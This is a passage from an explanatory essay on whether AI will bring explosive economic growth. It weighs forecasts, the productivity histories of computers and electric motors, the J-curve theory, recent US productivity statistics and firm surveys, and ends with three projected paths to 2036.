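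These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked as subject to change, and Jones and Tonetti issued a newer version in November. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner, so the dispute is partly about timing. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, though this may take decades.

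### Five assumptions

Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI is improving explosively but doubt that the economy will follow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies but stress that it is not a forecast.

They recommend thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles output in 15 years, which would already be a huge change. Growth of 16.6 per cent makes output ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

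Moll and Imas agree that a standard growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that it would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
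5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The first assumption could fail even in the software industry, where AI has already changed the work greatly. Suppose coding is a third of the work of making a new program, and the rest is deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI makes coding instantaneous but nothing else gets faster, the same staff can release only 50 per cent more programs. Hospitals and building firms, where much of the work is physical, would probably change even more slowly.

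The second assumption restates Quiggin's question. Imas expects people to keep paying for services they value partly because a human provides them. Patel interviewed him and the economist Phil Trammell about this "relational sector" in *What remains scarce after AGI?* Trammell is less sure that it will remain important. He grants in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that even a mild preference for human performers could keep labour's share of income high, because machines can multiply while the number of workers per person cannot. But he thinks other scarce goods will probably compete for the same money, and that people will feel they are giving up more by spending an evening at a concert when machines offer much better ways to spend it.

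Moll and Imas probably overstate their case when they say all five assumptions must hold. In the example with machines that can do every job, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year without any new technology, so the fifth assumption is unnecessary there. In *GATE*, growth passes 20 per cent while humans still do most tasks. The first two assumptions matter most, because neither route to explosive growth works if machines do not spread quickly or if spending moves to things they cannot make.

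Moll has bet on his view, though Imas has not. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Moll's side loses if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Moll has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and similar bets by three other people bring the totals to $240,000 and $60,000. These odds favour MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent. The bet is an imperfect test of Moll and Imas's essay, because growth of 12 per cent would contradict the essay but Moll would still win.

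### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts of growth under AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The table draws on Moll and Imas; Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*; Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025); and The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | AI adds about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth | Faster, Please! |
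| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | American growth below 2 per cent a year for a decade | Faster, Please! |
| Elon Musk | American growth of 4 per cent in 2027, perhaps more | The Tribune |
| ARK Invest, an investment firm | 7 per cent a year is plausible | Harford |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10 to 15 per cent a year | Moll and Imas |
| Epoch AI | Above 20 per cent a year under certain conditions | Harford |
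| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 30 per cent a year or more within a decade | Moll and Imas |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Doublings of the economy in the 2030s | Moll and Imas |

Some of these estimates describe what AI could do under favourable conditions, and others describe what is most likely. Some are also out of date. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do only about 5 per cent of tasks more cheaply than workers. The Economist, in an article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, observes that this assumption relied partly on research from 2023, when AI was much less capable. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate.

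Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues questioned economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and the public. The groups gave fairly similar odds for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, but disagreed more about its effects. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry's own specialists expected economic growth above 4 per cent a year.

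Moll and Imas think people in the industry generalise from their own surroundings, where AI has already transformed the work. Quiggin noticed the same tendency in 2005 among people whose lives centred on the internet. Moll and Imas also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth models. But economists also have habits of thought, formed by 150 years in which American income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) traces the dispute to such starting beliefs, which neither side has persuaded the other to change.

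Working for an AI company does not determine which side someone takes. Imas is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, and Jones joined Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing his article on weak links.

Some of the disagreement may also be about what GDP measures. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP tracks prosperity well across countries today but poorly across possible technological futures, so a future with slower GDP growth could often be the better one to live in. Baumol's cost disease suggests one reason. As a product becomes almost free, its share of total spending can shrink, so further improvements add little to GDP growth even if they matter a great deal to users.

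Jones, who with Tonetti projected 2.5 per cent growth in 2075, has also helped to model much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The 2.5 and 15 per cent projections differ mainly in how much work AI takes over and how quickly, which both models largely assume.

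## What the productivity record shows so far

Statistics on past productivity are more reliable than projections of growth under AI. If computers had begun an era of accelerating growth, output per hour should have kept rising faster after firms installed them, but in America it did so for about nine years.

### The computer boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, roughly half its earlier pace, while offices filled with computers. The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

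Part of the explanation was that computers made up too little of the capital stock to add much to total output, even if they improved very rapidly. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, pointed out in 1994 that computing equipment was still only about 2 per cent of business capital.

Growth then roughly doubled. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gives these averages for American business, in per cent a year.

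| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Computers clearly had much to do with the boom. Oliner and Sichel calculated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s. The economist John Fernald found in 2014 that the later slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Those industries seem to have made a one-time gain from reorganising and then returned to normal growth.

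The gain was modest by historical standards. Nine years of growth at 3.3 per cent instead of 1.5 left output per hour about 17 per cent higher than it would have been. On Gordon's long-run figures, fifty years of growth at 2.82 per cent instead of 1.5 left it about 90 per cent higher by 1970. Not all of either gain came from new technology, but the comparison favours the sceptics who think computing has mattered less than electricity and the combustion engine.

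Europe had no such boom, though its firms could buy the same computers. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer reported in 2008 that growth in output per hour across fifteen European Union countries fell from 2.4 per cent a year in 1973–1995 to 1.5 per cent in 1995–2006. So how firms used the technology mattered at least as much as having it, which is also the main lesson economists have drawn from electricity.

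### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David offered an answer to Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with a big motor and keeping the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, build lighter single-storey buildings, and switch off idle machines. All this required a new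 factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money.

David attributed roughly half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the spread of these motors. He published five years before the American computer boom began, so his explanation was also a fairly successful prediction. Firms first used computers in the early 1950s, and the benefit took more than forty years to appear.

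The analogy does not give a date for AI, though. Forty years after the microprocessor was 2011, in the middle of a slump in productivity growth, and forty years after the release of ChatGPT will be 2062. In 2013, Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, drew a different lesson from the age of electricity, when productivity growth accelerated from about 1915 to 1924, slowed for eight years, and accelerated again in the 1930s. If computing follows that pattern, the boom that ended in 2004 was the first of two. One earlier case can't show that a second boom is due, but it does show that the end of the first doesn't prove the technology was exhausted.

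### Gains that the statistics hide at first

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson turned the reorganisation argument into a theory of how productivity is mismeasured. A firm that adopts a new technology spends heavily on retraining staff, redesigning procedures and cleaning up its data. This work creates a kind of capital, since it will raise output for years, but statisticians mostly don't count that capital as output when the firm creates it. Measured productivity dips at first because they count the labour but miss most of what it produces. It climbs later, when output rises and they have no record of the capital behind it, so the whole path is shaped roughly like a J.

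The hidden part of productivity growth is approximately

true growth − measured growth = i · gᵢ − c · g_c

Here i is uncounted investment as a share of output, gᵢ is the growth rate of that investment, c is the share of income earned by the accumulated uncounted capital, and g_c is the growth rate of that capital. Suppose that early on, firms put 5 per cent of output into reorganisation and increase this investment by 30 per cent a year, while the existing stock earns 2 per cent of income and grows by 25 per cent a year. The statistics then understate growth by 1 percentage point a year (1.5 − 0.5). Suppose that later the investment is still 5 per cent of output but grows by only 3 per cent a year, while the stock earns 8 per cent of income and grows by 10 per cent a year. The statistics then overstate growth by 0.65 percentage points a year (0.8 − 0.15).

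People could use a theory that predicts weak figures first and strong ones later to excuse any disappointing technology for decades, so the theory needs a separate measure of the hidden capital. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer this capital from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and machines would cost, the difference may reflect know-how that accountants left out. On this basis, they estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017.

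Those two figures imply that the statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between 2004 and 2017. In Li's table, growth in total factor productivity fell by 1.5 percentage points after 2004, so unmeasured investment in computers explains at most a small part of the slowdown.

The same method gives a more hopeful result for AI. In *The AI productivity boom has begun*, Mukherjee describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists that measured how closely the share prices of firms outside the software industry follow an index of AI companies. The share prices of firms that spend more on programmers followed the index more closely. The economists conclude that between November 2022 and December 2025, AI raised the market's valuation of software engineering by as much as a permanent 32.6 per cent rise in its productivity would have.

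If programmers account for 3 per cent of the economy's costs, that rise would lift total output once, by about 1 per cent. It is also an estimate of what investors expect. High share prices can reflect either know-how or a bubble, which weakens the J-curve evidence most in the years when people are keenest to use it.

### The figures since 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November, put American output per hour outside farming 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. The recent rate equals the average since 1947, so productivity growth has returned to normal after fifteen poor years.

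AI is probably not the main cause of the pickup in productivity growth so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI and that AI's effect still appears small. They expect large and lasting effects later. Li compared each industry's contribution to growth in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019. Of the four industries that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more than before.

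Part of the improvement could be a miscount of hours. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes that many employers leave unauthorised immigrants out of the state insurance records that statisticians use to correct their employment surveys. If the number of these workers changes, measured hours diverge from actual hours, which distorts measured output per hour.

The hours that go into free services are a smaller problem. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* objects that the statistics count the hours of the engineers behind Facebook's free calls but not their output. But the institute says there were only a couple of hundred of these engineers, far too few to move the national average.

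The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour rose by 6.7 per cent in the United States between the end of 2019 and mid-2024, compared with 0.9 per cent in the euro area. Capital Economics, a consultancy, has since described American productivity growth as significantly stronger than in other developed economies. European firms can use the same AI models as American ones, but that does not rule out AI as a cause of the gap, because computers helped to cause an American productivity boom in the 1990s that Europe missed.

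### Why two American series disagree

Output per hour can rise because of better methods or more equipment, but also because workers are more skilled or because firms use people and machines more intensively. If a bakery's staff work harder to meet a rush of orders, they might bake 10 per cent more bread per hour without being any more skilled. The San Francisco Fed publishes a productivity series designed to isolate the effect of better technology. Since nobody records how hard people work, Fernald's method estimates it mainly from the length of the working week, assuming that firms that ask for longer hours also ask for more effort.

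By Li's figures, productivity has grown 2.5 per cent a year since 2023. More capital and more intensive use of resources contributed 1.3 points and better technology 0.7, which leaves about half a point for skills. The speed-up since 2022 has therefore come mostly from equipment and effort. Data centres are part of that equipment, so building them can raise national output per hour even if their customers have not yet benefited.

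The adjusted series is very noisy from one quarter to the next. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page gave these annualised rates in August, in per cent:

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Total factor productivity | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Harder use of people and machines | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 |
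| Adjusted total factor productivity | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 |

Each figure in the last row is the second row minus the third, apart from rounding. Adjusted productivity fell by 0.42 per cent over the four quarters. It is more likely that the method overestimated how much harder people were working, or that the output figures were too low, than that American technology got worse during the largest investment boom in its history. In September, after the Fed had published this table, statisticians revised the output data, raising their estimate of growth in business output per hour for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.2 per cent to 2.0.

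The economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) bases a pessimistic case on the gap between the two series. It contrasts headline growth of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 with growth of 0.2 per cent in what Frey calls a cleaner measure of labour productivity. That measure is adjusted total factor productivity, so the gap reflects capital and skills as well as effort. Frey also compares one quarter's annualised rate with a change over a whole year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first put headline growth for that quarter at 2.8 per cent, then revised it. Frey is right that growth in the underlying measure is weak, but his two figures aren't enough to establish how much of the headline growth is illusory.

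Frey attributes the weak productivity record to what he calls a "verification tax". Earlier software followed fixed instructions, so a spreadsheet could spread a user's mistake but would not make up arithmetic. A language model produces plausible errors, and in law, medicine or finance someone accountable has to find them. The worker therefore saves only the drafting time the model removes, minus the time spent checking the draft. In one large study, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14 per cent on average, with the largest gains among novices, because the tasks were standardised and the answers were easy to judge.

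As evidence that AI can slow work down, Frey cites METR's trial in early 2025, in which experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools. METR's repeat of the trial later that year no longer found a slowdown, so the time programmers lose to checking AI output seems to have fallen already. It should fall fastest where a machine can do the checking, as with code that has to pass tests. Frey's argument is much harder to answer for work such as legal briefs, which have no such test.

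### What firms report

Surveys avoid the problems of national accounts by asking managers directly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

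NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports survey answers collected between November 2025 and January 2026. The answers cover three years, most of them before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves, so the survey is better evidence about chatbots than about today's agents.

American finance chiefs gave higher figures in another survey of almost 750 firms. They credited AI investment with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025 and expected 3.0 per cent in 2026, according to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*, published by the Richmond Fed. The two surveys could both be right, since the average would be 1.8 per cent if nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 18 per cent. But the samples and questions differ, and managers who have just paid for a technology may not judge it reliably. The typical firm in this survey has 118 employees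 and planned to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary even more than estimates of its effect. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that 22 per cent of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. The survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and most American firms are small. A firm can also count as using AI even if it uses it very little. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4 per cent of a forty-hour week.

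### How fast AI can spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people start using the products, and organisations then change their habits, staffing and rules around them. Each of these four stages has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in the first does not raise the limit on the last.

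The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or a power company has to see a system work reliably under its own conditions before depending on it, and gathering that evidence is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also discount the early figures on adoption. One survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

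The economists who ran that survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, emphasised how quickly people had adopted the technology. Personal computers had taken three years to reach about 20 per cent of people, and the internet had taken two. A chatbot needs no new wiring and hardly any training. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, suggested in February 2026 that people and businesses were taking it up because of its humanlike interface.

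In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied more broadly that professionals such as doctors were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and that a self-improving AI inside a laboratory would not depend on diffusion through the economy. The second point limits what productivity figures can prove, because AI research employs a tiny share of the workforce. Machines could speed up that research enormously for a year or two with hardly any effect on national output.

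The most original argument for fast diffusion is that AI may help to install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a capable AI agent could write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, read the manuals and teach the staff. If it could use the same screens as a human employee, the firm might not need to reorganise much. The dip in the J-curve would then be shorter and shallower than it was for computers.

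This is plausible for office work, but an agent cannot grant itself a licence or take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads the Federal Reserve's task force on AI, made a similar distinction at a conference in November. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* reports that he expects quick adoption in fields such as media and electronics and slow adoption in health care, education and housing, where government rules get in the way. He thought the economic effects would disappoint utopians and doomers alike, even though a technology investor has reason to promise more.

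The evidence so far supports both sides because each side measures something different. People have started using AI faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, but they spend little time using it, and most firms have barely changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the changes firms make after they start using AI, so more users or better models would not refute it, but large measured productivity gains in several of the regulated industries within a few years would.

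### Three paths to 2036

Frey thinks America would be fortunate to match even the short computer boom. Gordon's history and Neumann's comparison with container shipping similarly suggest a few good years followed by a return to slow growth. Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which gains arrive one industry after another for decades, fits a long boom better, as does Perez's hoped-for golden age. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis expect growth to keep accelerating. Professional forecasters expect slower growth than in all but the mildest of these scenarios. Goldman Sachs, which Faster, Please! calls about the most bullish of the big banks, expects the whole American economy to grow by just over 2 per cent a year.

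For comparison, all three paths start in 2026 with output per hour set at 100 and growing at the recent rate of 2.5 per cent a year. If the present boom began in 2023 and lasts nine years, like the last one, it will end in 2031. On the third path, the growth rate rises by a fifth every year.

| Path | Growth, per cent a year | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short boom | 2.5 to 2031, then 1.5 | 105 | 113 | 122 |
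| Long boom | 2.5 throughout | 105 | 113 | 128 |
| Continued acceleration | 3.0 in 2027, rising to 15.5 in 2036 | 107 | 124 | 210 |

On the third path, output per hour grows by only 3.6 per cent in 2028. It grew almost that fast in 2024, at 3.2 per cent, before slowing to 2.3 per cent in 2025. The acceleration would become hard to dismiss around 2030 or 2031, when growth reaches 5 or 6 per cent, and unmistakable by 2036.

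Telling a short productivity boom from a long one takes years. If productivity growth in a typical year differs from its trend by 1.25 percentage points, the average over n years is uncertain by about 1.25/√n points. A 1-point change in the trend reaches twice this uncertainty only after about six years. The rise from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent since 2023 has not yet reached that threshold, and a fall back to 1.5 per cent after 2031 might not reach it until 2037.

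More elaborate statistical methods produce similar results. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy is always in a state of either fast or slow growth. Based on data to the end of 2025, the model puts the probability that America was in the fast state at 57 per cent using output per hour and 21 per cent using adjusted total factor productivity.

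Optimists can point out that the same model, given only the data up to 1997, also gave uncertain results about a boom that was already well under way. Output per hour grew faster than total factor productivity then too, as firms invested before the gains arrived. But the first few years would look the same if heavy investment led to little gain. If spending on data centres levels off while adjusted productivity keeps growing by 0.7 per cent a year or less, the contribution of new capital will fade, and so will much of the present boom.
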